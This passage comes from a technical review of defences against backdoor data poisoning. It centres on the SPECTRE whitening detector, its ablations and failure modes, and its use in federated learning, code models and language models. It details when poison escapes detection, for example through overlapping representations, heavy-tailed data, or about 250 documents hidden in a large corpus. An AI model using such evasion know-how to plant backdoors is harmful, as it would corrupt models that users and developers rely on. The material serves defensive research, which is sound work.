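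The label-consistent attacks made the deer images harder to recognise in three ways. Two used adversarial perturbations, which are small changes calculated to confuse a network. One of these limited the overall size of the change (ℓ2), and the other limited the change to any single value (ℓ∞). The third used a GAN to blend the deer with another class.

| Method | Poisoned images | Attack success, no defence | PCA | Clustering | SPECTRE |
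|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 250 | 93.2% | 250 | 140 | 250 |
| ℓ2 | 125 | 84.3% | 1 | 17 | 125 |
| ℓ2 | 62 | 85.6% | 0 | 5 | 62 |
| ℓ∞ | 250 | 89.4% | 250 | 245 | 250 |
| ℓ∞ | 125 | 74.4% | 0 | 24 | 125 |
| GAN | 250 | 58.4% | 47 | 78 | 250 |
| GAN | 125 | 68.0% | 28 | 20 | 125 |
| GAN | 62 | 26.1% | 0 | 2 | 62 |

SPECTRE removed every poisoned image in all these cases. The researchers didn't retrain networks for this family of attacks, but with no poisoned images left, nothing would plant the backdoor.

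Under the ℓ2 attack, the PCA defence removed all 250 poisoned images when there were 250, but only one when there were 125. A drop this sudden is plausible, because halving the number of poisoned images roughly halves the variance they add. If the poisoned direction then has only the second-largest variance, the top component may no longer contain any of the signal. The comparison isn't exact, since each attack involved training a new network, which learned its own representations.

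All these experiments used one data set. *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) later reported several attacks that SPECTRE missed completely on traffic-sign images.

### Which components made the difference

Hayase and colleagues tested two reduced versions of SPECTRE. One kept the projection and the QUE score but left out whitening. The other whitened by the ordinary covariance of the poisoned class instead of the robust estimate. The table shows how many poisoned images each version removed in 11 of their 18 attacks.

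| Attack | Poisoned images | No whitening | Ordinary whitening | Robust whitening (SPECTRE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel, 1-way | 500 | 471 | 471 | 500 |
| Pixel, 1-way | 250 | 131 | 203 | 249 |
| Pixel, 1-way | 125 | 0 | 51 | 124 |
| Pixel, 3-way | 250 | 0 | 119 | 245 |
| Periodic, 1-way | 500 | 19 | 421 | 493 |
| Periodic, 2-way | 500 | 457 | 407 | 493 |
| Periodic, 2-way | 125 | 0 | 0 | 124 |
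| ℓ2 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| ℓ2 | 125 | 1 | 125 | 125 |
| GAN | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| GAN | 250 | 246 | 239 | 250 |

In the one-pixel attack with 250 poisoned images, the detector removed 131 of them without whitening, 203 with ordinary whitening and 249 with robust whitening. The change from ordinary to robust whitening probably matters most to the final result, because ordinary whitening leaves 47 poisoned images, not far below the 62 that were enough for a partly successful backdoor.

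Only some attacks required robust whitening. In the 2-way periodic attack with 125 images, SPECTRE found 124 poisoned images, while neither reduced version found any. In three attacks (ℓ2 with 500 and 250 images, and GAN with 500), all the versions and the PCA defence removed all the poison. In the ℓ2 attack with 125 images, whitening was necessary, but the ordinary covariance was good enough. The full SPECTRE always removed at least as many poisoned images as either reduced version.

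Ordinary whitening leaves no top component to find, so the QUE score presumably behaves roughly like squared length. That would explain why this version did well against 500 images with one altered pixel, where squared length also worked. Ordinary whitening can also make detection worse, as in the 2-way periodic attack with 500 images, where adding it reduced the number removed from 457 to 407.

SPECTRE can outperform the PCA defence even without whitening. In the GAN attack with 250 images, the PCA defence removed 47, while SPECTRE without whitening removed 246. This version differs from the PCA defence mainly in scoring examples along several directions instead of one, so the scoring seems to account for most of the gain. In the one-pixel attack with 125 images, neither the PCA defence nor SPECTRE without whitening removed any.

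Hayase and colleagues also compared whitening by the robust estimate with whitening by the true clean covariance, which they could calculate because they had planted the poison themselves. In plots of the 3-way pixel attack with 500 images, the poisoned examples were separable from the clean ones after either kind of whitening. This supports using the robust filter in practice, even though the sample was far smaller than the filter's theoretical guarantee requires.

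### Other choices of labels

Hayase and colleagues claim in their abstract that SPECTRE completely removes backdoors whenever the benchmark attacks succeed, and in their conclusion they describe success "in all regimes we tested on". The main experiments support this claim for trucks labelled as deer. An appendix reports pixel attacks on the other nine of the ten label pairs they mention, and some of those results contradict the claim.

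In each of the 18 single-pixel attacks in the appendix, SPECTRE removed at least 493 of the poisoned images when there were 500, and at least 118 when there were 125. After retraining, the attack success rate was below 3% for every pair of classes except dogs labelled as cats, where it was about 7%. That may be ordinary confusion between similar animals rather than a surviving backdoor. In one of Tran and colleagues' attacks with cat as the target, a network trained only on clean data labelled 8.0% of the triggered images as cats.

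The 3-way attacks were harder. The table gives the results with 125 poisoned images.

| True class → target label | Attack success, no defence | Poisoned images removed by SPECTRE | Attack success after SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane → truck | 86.8% | 47 | 2.5% |
| Automobile → horse | 59.8% | 122 | 0.1% |
| Bird → dog | 59.8% | 27 | 19.6% |
| Cat → ship | 44.8% | 113 | 0.5% |
| Deer → automobile | 53.6% | 0 | 34.6% |
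| Dog → cat | 53.3% | 1 | 66.8% |
| Frog → bird | 20.8% | 0 | 21.1% |
| Horse → airplane | 57.4% | 108 | 1.4% |
| Ship → frog | 91.8% | 119 | 0.2% |

(The appendix prints nearly identical undefended rates for the automobile and bird attacks at every size, so one set is probably a copying mistake.)

In three of the nine attacks, SPECTRE removed at most one of the 125 poisoned images. Random removal would have caught between four and five on average, so the score did not help find the poison in these cases. The backdoor survived all three times. It became more effective in the attack that labelled dogs as cats, although a single retraining run can't show whether the defence caused the increase. The PCA defence removed six poisoned images in that attack, but the backdoor still worked 51.6% of the time after retraining.

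More poison did not always make SPECTRE reliable. With 500 poisoned images in the 3-way attack, it removed between 300 and 498. For airplanes labelled as trucks, it removed 374, and the remaining 126 were enough for a backdoor that worked 57.6% of the time. The older PCA defence removed only 15 in the same attack and left a success rate of 99.7%. SPECTRE did much better than the PCA defence in most of these tests.

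Hayase and colleagues acknowledge in the appendix that no defence worked well in some cases. They suspect that the network merges the clean and poisoned representations before the layer they examined. If so, the whitened separation ρ at that layer would be small, and even knowing the true clean covariance would not help. The appendix does not report which k the rule selected, so a poor choice of k could also explain the failures. They knew which images were poisoned, so they could have distinguished between these explanations by measuring ρ at several layers and trying other values of k, but they left the question for future work.

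## Where whitening detectors fail

The theory behind whitening detectors assumes that clean examples are roughly Gaussian and form one group, that the poison lies far from them, and that the defender filters the data once. Any of these assumptions can fail in practice.

### Clean examples of very different lengths

In high dimensions, whitened Gaussian examples all have nearly the same length. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) studied detectors that flag unfamiliar images by their whitened distance from known classes, and found that the lengths of image representations vary much more than a Gaussian model predicts. The detectors missed unfamiliar images with short representations. Dividing every representation by its own length before computing the covariance brought the data closer to Gaussian and improved detection.

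Even after whitening, a single long clean example can add as much variance as the poison does. If its whitened length is L and the sample has n examples, it adds about L²/n to the variance along its own direction. In the running example, the 125 poisoned examples together add 0.595, and one clean example of whitened length 55, about five and a half times the typical length, adds as much.

Statisticians often describe such data with an elliptical model, in which each centred example is ξΣ^(1/2)u. Here u is a uniformly random direction and ξ is a random radius that sets the example's whitened length. Gaussian data are the special case in which ξ² follows a chi-squared distribution. *Limiting behavior of bilinear forms for the resolvent of sample covariance matrices* (2023) shows that elliptical data keep the usual spike limits, including Bai and Yao's function ψ, if the variance of ξ² grows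 more slowly than the square of the dimension. For Gaussian data in 100 dimensions, that variance is 200, far below 100² = 10,000.

A few long examples are enough to exceed that level. Suppose that 1% of the running example's data, clean and poisoned alike, are five times as long as the rest, and that the average variance is still 1 in every direction. The variance of ξ² is then about 38,000. Solving the random matrix equations for this case gives an upper bulk edge of about 1.98 instead of 1.30, and the smallest detectable separation ρ rises from 2.4 to about 5.2. The poison has ρ = 5, so it no longer shows in the eigenvalues, even though the defender has whitened by the true covariance.

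Larger spikes can still be visible. *Extreme eigenvalues of sample covariance matrices under generalized elliptical models with applications* (2023) allows unbounded radii and shows that, under an added condition, the eigenvalues of the spikes separate from the others, so a sequential test can count them. *The Spurious Factor Dilemma* (2025) addresses a similar problem in finance, where heavy tails can create apparent common factors. It treats data without finite fourth moments as a separate, more serious case.

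Long examples also interfere with the robust filter, which compares the variance of quadratic functions with their variance under a Gaussian. In the same example, the squared length of a clean pair difference has about 96 times its Gaussian variance, while the quadratic that would reveal the poison has only 2.25 times its Gaussian variance. The filter will therefore remove the long examples first. This is harmless if there are only 51 of them and the filter then continues. But if the lengths have a smooth heavy tail, other unusually long examples will remain after each removal, and the filter may reach its removal limit before it gets to the poison.

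#### Robust scatter estimators

Another family of estimators gives long examples less weight instead of removing them. Maronna's estimator is a matrix Ĉ that solves

Ĉ = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ'Ĉ⁻¹xᵢ/d) xᵢxᵢ',

where d is the dimension and the weight function w falls as an example's whitened length grows. Tyler's estimator uses w(s) = 1/s, so only the direction of each example matters. *The random matrix regime of Maronna's M-estimator* (2014) shows that under elliptical noise Maronna's estimator behaves like a classical random matrix model, which makes many existing results available for it. *Robust spiked random matrices and a robust G-MUSIC estimator* (2014) adds that the ordinary sample covariance produces the same kind of spike for a rare outlying example as for a real direction of variance in the population, while robust scatter estimators can tell the two apart.

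Tyler's estimator handles differences in length but does little about the poison. In the original running example, poisoned examples have an average squared length of 125, against 100 for clean ones, so the estimator gives them only about 15% less weight. Whitening by that estimate would leave the poisoned direction with only about 5% more variance than the others, which is too little to detect. Each poisoned example looks fairly ordinary alone, and they are unusual only because many of them share a direction. A defender with heavy-tailed data therefore probably needs to equalise the lengths first and then run a filter that removes groups. In the 1% case, dividing each whitened example by its length would leave a shift of about 4.9, above the usual threshold of 2.4.

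Extreme values can also occur in single coordinates, where equalising lengths is less natural but standardising each coordinate helps to some extent. In *Staircase phase transitions for the extreme eigenvalues of heavy-tailed sample correlation matrices*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) allowed independent entries with infinite fourth moments and found that one large entry does not create an outlying eigenvalue after standardisation. Outlying eigenvalues appear when the same example has large entries in two or more coordinates. How often this happens depends on the tail and the aspect ratio.

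### Rare clean subgroups

Suppose that a few of the clean deer pictures show deer in snow, and that the network represents them differently from the others. If they make up a fraction η of the class and their mean differs from that of the other pictures by Γ, then by the mixture identity they add η(1−η)ΓΓ' to the covariance. Poison adds a term of the same form, so a defender can't tell from the covariance alone whether an added direction comes from poison or from a clean subgroup like the snow pictures.

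Whether whitening amplifies the subgroup depends on which covariance the defender uses. The true clean covariance Σ includes the snow pictures, so whitening by it gives their direction a variance of 1, like any other. A robust estimate uses a filter that removes small distant groups. If the filter removes the snow pictures, the estimated variance along Γ will be too low, and whitening will stretch that direction as it does the poisoned one.

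For example, suppose 125 of the 5,000 clean examples form such a subgroup and another 125 examples are poisoned. Each group is 5 standard deviations from the ordinary clean examples, and the two groups lie in perpendicular directions. If the robust estimate leaves out both groups, their QUE scores have the same distribution. Removing the 188 highest-scoring examples then takes about 94 from each group, so the defender loses three quarters of the snow pictures and keeps about 31 poisoned ones.

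Trusted examples could help distinguish a clean subgroup from poison, because a direction that also varies in trusted data is less suspicious. But the trusted sample must contain the subgroup in roughly the right proportion. A hand-checked set of 1,000 deer pictures would include about 25 snow pictures if it were drawn at random, but perhaps none if the checker chose typical deer.

Granziol and Flynn (2025), in *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning*, split the covariance of the raw inputs into the scatter within clusters and the scatter between cluster means. They argue that every cluster with an appreciable number of examples can produce an outlying eigenvalue, but a small change to a small fraction of the inputs should not. This explains why natural clusters are often easier to see than poison. They conclude that the input covariance is poorly suited to detecting poison, and instead measure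 how sharply the trained model's loss curves as the input changes. Their argument doesn't rule out detectors that use representations, since training can enlarge the shift that a small trigger causes.

Measured false-positive rates are scarce. SPECTRE reports how many clean images it removed, but not whether they came disproportionately from particular subgroups. The nearest evidence comes from genetic data, where the robust filter removed people from under-represented regions, but those subgroups were much smaller.

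Tests on code at least show roughly how much clean data was removed in total. Le and colleagues removed a fixed 10% or 15% of the training data in every run, so when the attacker had poisoned only 1%, at least 90% of the removed functions must have been clean. The retrained models' code summaries mostly changed by about one point or less on average in BLEU, a 100-point measure of similarity to reference texts. Losing a rare kind of function from the training data would barely change that average.

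After examining the functions that their detector misjudged, Le and colleagues suggest that length and complexity can magnify a clean function's representation until it looks poisoned. Their figures support this only weakly. At 1% poisoning, the clean functions that the detector flagged averaged 80 tokens with one model, while the poisoned functions that it missed averaged 114. With another model, the averages were 89 and 74. The comparison also leaves out the clean functions that the detector kept, so it can't show that the flagged ones were unusual.

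### Poison that overlaps with clean data

If the network represents poisoned and clean examples in almost the same way, ρ is small and no rescaling helps. Some researchers have designed attacks to cause this, and any detector that uses the same representations is vulnerable to them.

*Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026) measured the overlap for ten attacks on four image data sets. One of its measures is the silhouette score, which is near 1 when each example is much closer to its own group than to the other and near 0 when the groups overlap. The table gives results on CIFAR-10 with 150 poisoned images, or 0.3% of the training set.

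| Attack | Attack success | Silhouette score, poisoned training images | Shift of triggered test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple patch | 100% | 0.355 | 2.54 |
| Patch attack designed to reduce separation | 92.2% | 0.050 | 1.91 |
| Clean-label attack | 98.9% | −0.007 | 1.90 |

Judged by silhouette score, two very successful attacks appear to leave almost no separation. However, Tajalli and colleagues computed the scores on t-SNE maps, which mainly preserve each point's nearest neighbours. Such a map can lose a low-variance direction along which the groups are far apart, which is the kind of direction whitening is meant to recover. The last column measures the shift along directions that matter for classification, and the two attacks keep about three quarters of the simple patch's shift. This measure uses test images, whose triggers can be stronger than those in training, so it isn't conclusive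 either. Measuring ρ directly on the poisoned training images would settle how much separation remains.

A small separation can also mean that the attack failed. The attack designed to reduce separation worked only 30.1% of the time on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the images poisoned, and less than 3% of the time on three other data sets with 0.3% poisoned. Of the 76 combinations of attack, data set and poison share, 15 had a success rate below 60%. Tajalli and colleagues therefore advise against calling an attack stealthy without reporting how well it works.

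They also ran ten defences, including SPECTRE and the PCA defence, on two of the data sets. The outcomes depended on the attack. After allowing for the data set and the attack's initial success, they found that the outcomes for detectors working on representations or individual samples were most closely associated with the measures of separation in representations. The theory predicts this, but the finding is about groups of defences, not SPECTRE in particular.

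Separation also depends on the network's architecture. The ranking of attacks by separation was similar on two convolutional networks (a rank correlation of 0.73), but the ranking on a vision transformer was much less similar to that on the main convolutional network (0.35), partly because some attacks barely worked on the transformer. SPECTRE's original results all came from a convolutional network, so they may not hold for other architectures.

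### Filtering in every training round

A defender who trains once can tolerate a few missed examples, but a model that trains continuously on new data accumulates the misses.

Wang and colleagues, who include two of SPECTRE's designers, studied this problem in federated learning, where a central server receives updates from clients in every round but never sees their individual examples. The server applied SPECTRE to each client's average representation of the target label and filtered out suspicious clients. In the failure they call backdoor leakage, the filter removes most malicious updates in each round, but the few that get through accumulate until the model learns the backdoor.

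On EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, the attack succeeded 99.0% of the time against SPECTRE when 15% of clients were malicious. It succeeded 99.5% of the time against a version of SPECTRE that filtered gradients instead of representations, and at least 98% of the time against every other existing defence in the comparison. Even with 3% malicious clients, the attack's success rate eventually approached 100% against every existing defence.

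Their remedy, shadow learning, still uses SPECTRE but asks less of it. The server trains two models:

1. The backbone model trains continuously on updates from all clients, including malicious ones. It becomes good at the main task and also learns the backdoor.
2. Once the backbone has converged on the target label, the server uses its representations to build a SPECTRE filter.
3. A second model, the shadow model, trains from scratch on the clients that pass the filter, and the server stops its training early.
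4. At test time, the backbone classifies every input. If it predicts the target label, the shadow model makes the final decision.

Early stopping works because a network learns a rare backdoor more slowly than the main task. With 3% malicious clients on EMNIST, the main task reached 99% accuracy while the attack succeeded at most 1% of the time. With 25%, the network learned the backdoor first. The filter can therefore miss a few malicious clients, as long as it removes enough of them for early stopping to work. When the distribution of the target label changes, the server trains a new shadow model.

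The table compares attack success rates for SPECTRE alone and for shadow learning.

| Malicious clients | EMNIST, SPECTRE | EMNIST, shadow learning | CIFAR-10, SPECTRE | CIFAR-10, shadow learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 99.0% | 0.7% | 75.8% | 1.4% |
| 25% | 99.3% | 1.0% | 88.3% | 3.6% |
| 35% | 100% | 3.1% | 89.3% | 9.7% |
| 45% | 100% | 5.0% | 90.9% | 18.7% |

Accuracy on ordinary EMNIST images stayed above 99.5%. When the data changed over time, retraining with SPECTRE every 400 rounds did much worse than shadow learning, so retraining alone doesn't explain shadow learning's advantage.

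Those tests gave every client a random share of the data. When clients had the uneven data of the original collection and 15% of them were malicious, the attack succeeded against shadow learning 3.1% of the time. The rate was 1.1% if clients sent a representation for each example instead of an average, and 57.2% if they sent one average over all their labels. With uneven data, clean clients differ from one another for reasons unrelated to an attack, which is the subgroup problem with clients in place of images.

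*SCRUB-FL* cleans the model after training instead. Clients find suspicious examples with the older PCA-style scores and clustering, then train small generators to imitate those examples. The server combines the generators and trains the finished model to give no confident answer on their output. In tests with up to 40% malicious clients, attack success fell to as little as 3.9%, with accuracy above 91%. The method assumes that malicious clients poison their data but otherwise follow the protocol, including training generators on their own suspicious examples, which a determined attacker might not do.

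### Distilled images, code and language models

An early independent test put SPECTRE in a very unfavourable setting. In *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) attacked a process that compresses a training set into a few synthetic images, typically ten per class. They gave SPECTRE equal numbers of clean and backdoored synthetic images from the target class. Its accuracy at telling them apart averaged 61% over 16 combinations of data set, network and distillation method, and ranged from 20% to 100%, where guessing would give 50%. They rightly conclude that SPECTRE is unreliable against their attack. The test gives little evidence about how SPECTRE performs on a class of 5,000 images, because a few dozen images at most are too few to estimate a covariance in many dimensions, and a robust estimator needs a clean majority, which is missing when half the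 images are poisoned.

Work on code models mostly uses the PCA defence or its relatives, without whitening. Le and colleagues found that the settings researchers usually copy were not the best in six of nine attack scenarios. In one of them, changing the settings cut the attack's success rate after the defence from 100% to 4.3%. In another, the best setting still left it at 99.0%. They also tested the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder, a newer language model for code, at 1% poisoning. Using 50 components instead of ten halved the attack's success rate for two kinds of trigger, from 100% to 50% and from 25% to 12.5%, but left it at 100% for the third. The Qwen2.5-Coder rates are all multiples of 12.5%, which suggests very few test cases.

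In every Qwen run, poison made up less than 0.1% of the data left after the defence. The backdoor often survived anyway, so a detector's hit rate can be a misleading measure of protection. Across all the main experiments, the share of poison removed had a rank correlation of 0.31 with the defence's success, compared with 0.76 for the share of the remaining data that was clean.

The PCA-style detector does worse still when the poisoned code has no explicit trigger. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* tested this on three models with up to 20% poisoning. The best F1 score, which combines the share of poison found with the share of alarms that are correct, was 0.34 out of 1. Whitening might help if the poison is hidden behind natural variation, but not if the models represent poisoned and clean code alike. The study's results are consistent with both explanations.

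No published test appears to exist in which SPECTRE, or any other detector that whitens by an estimated clean covariance, filters poisoned training data for a large language model. The nearest work uses parts of the method for other purposes:

- *From Theory to Practice* (2025) standardises text embeddings feature by feature before searching for the main directions of variance, in order to filter the examples placed in a model's prompt. This is not full whitening.
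- *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) used models that researchers had trained to make errors in one context, when the prompt mentions Bob, but not in another, when it mentions Alice. The detector fitted a Gaussian to signals from the model's layers on easy Alice examples and flagged inputs at a large whitened distance.
- *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) tried QUE scores on the activations of similar models. On a sentiment task, the probability of ranking an anomalous input above a normal one was 0.975 for a Mistral model and 0.789 for a Meta model when the detector combined all layers. Single layers averaged only 0.746 and 0.635.

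The last result is encouraging for QUE scoring, but it comes from the task of noticing unusual behaviour while a model is in use, with trusted examples available. Finding a few poisoned documents in a huge training set is much harder. If m of n examples are poisoned and the data have d dimensions, a whitened spike is detectable when approximately ρ² > √(dn)/m. With 4,096 dimensions and 250 poisoned documents, ρ must exceed about 5 in a set of 10,000 documents and about 28 in a set of 10 million. Since about 250 documents can be enough to plant a backdoor in models of very different sizes, adding clean data makes this kind of detection harder without necessarily weakening the attack. A defender would need some way to divide the corpus so that the poison is concentrated in one part, as grouping by target label does for images.

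Recent detectors for language models use other signals. *GradSentry* (2026) computes the gradient that each fine-tuning example produces at the model's output layer and flags examples whose gradients spread over unusually many directions, a pattern that was similar across several models. *CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) compares a model's hidden states before and after fine-tuning on an unlabelled set of prompts, using a sparse autoencoder to filter out changes of style. CANARY separated contaminated models from clean ones perfectly at 1% contamination across four architectures, while the harmful behaviour didn't appear in generated text until contamination exceeded 7.5%. It audits a whole model, so its result isn't directly comparable with results from detectors that rank individual training examples. Neither method needs an estimate of the clean covariance, and neither paper tests whether whitening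 would have worked on the same data.
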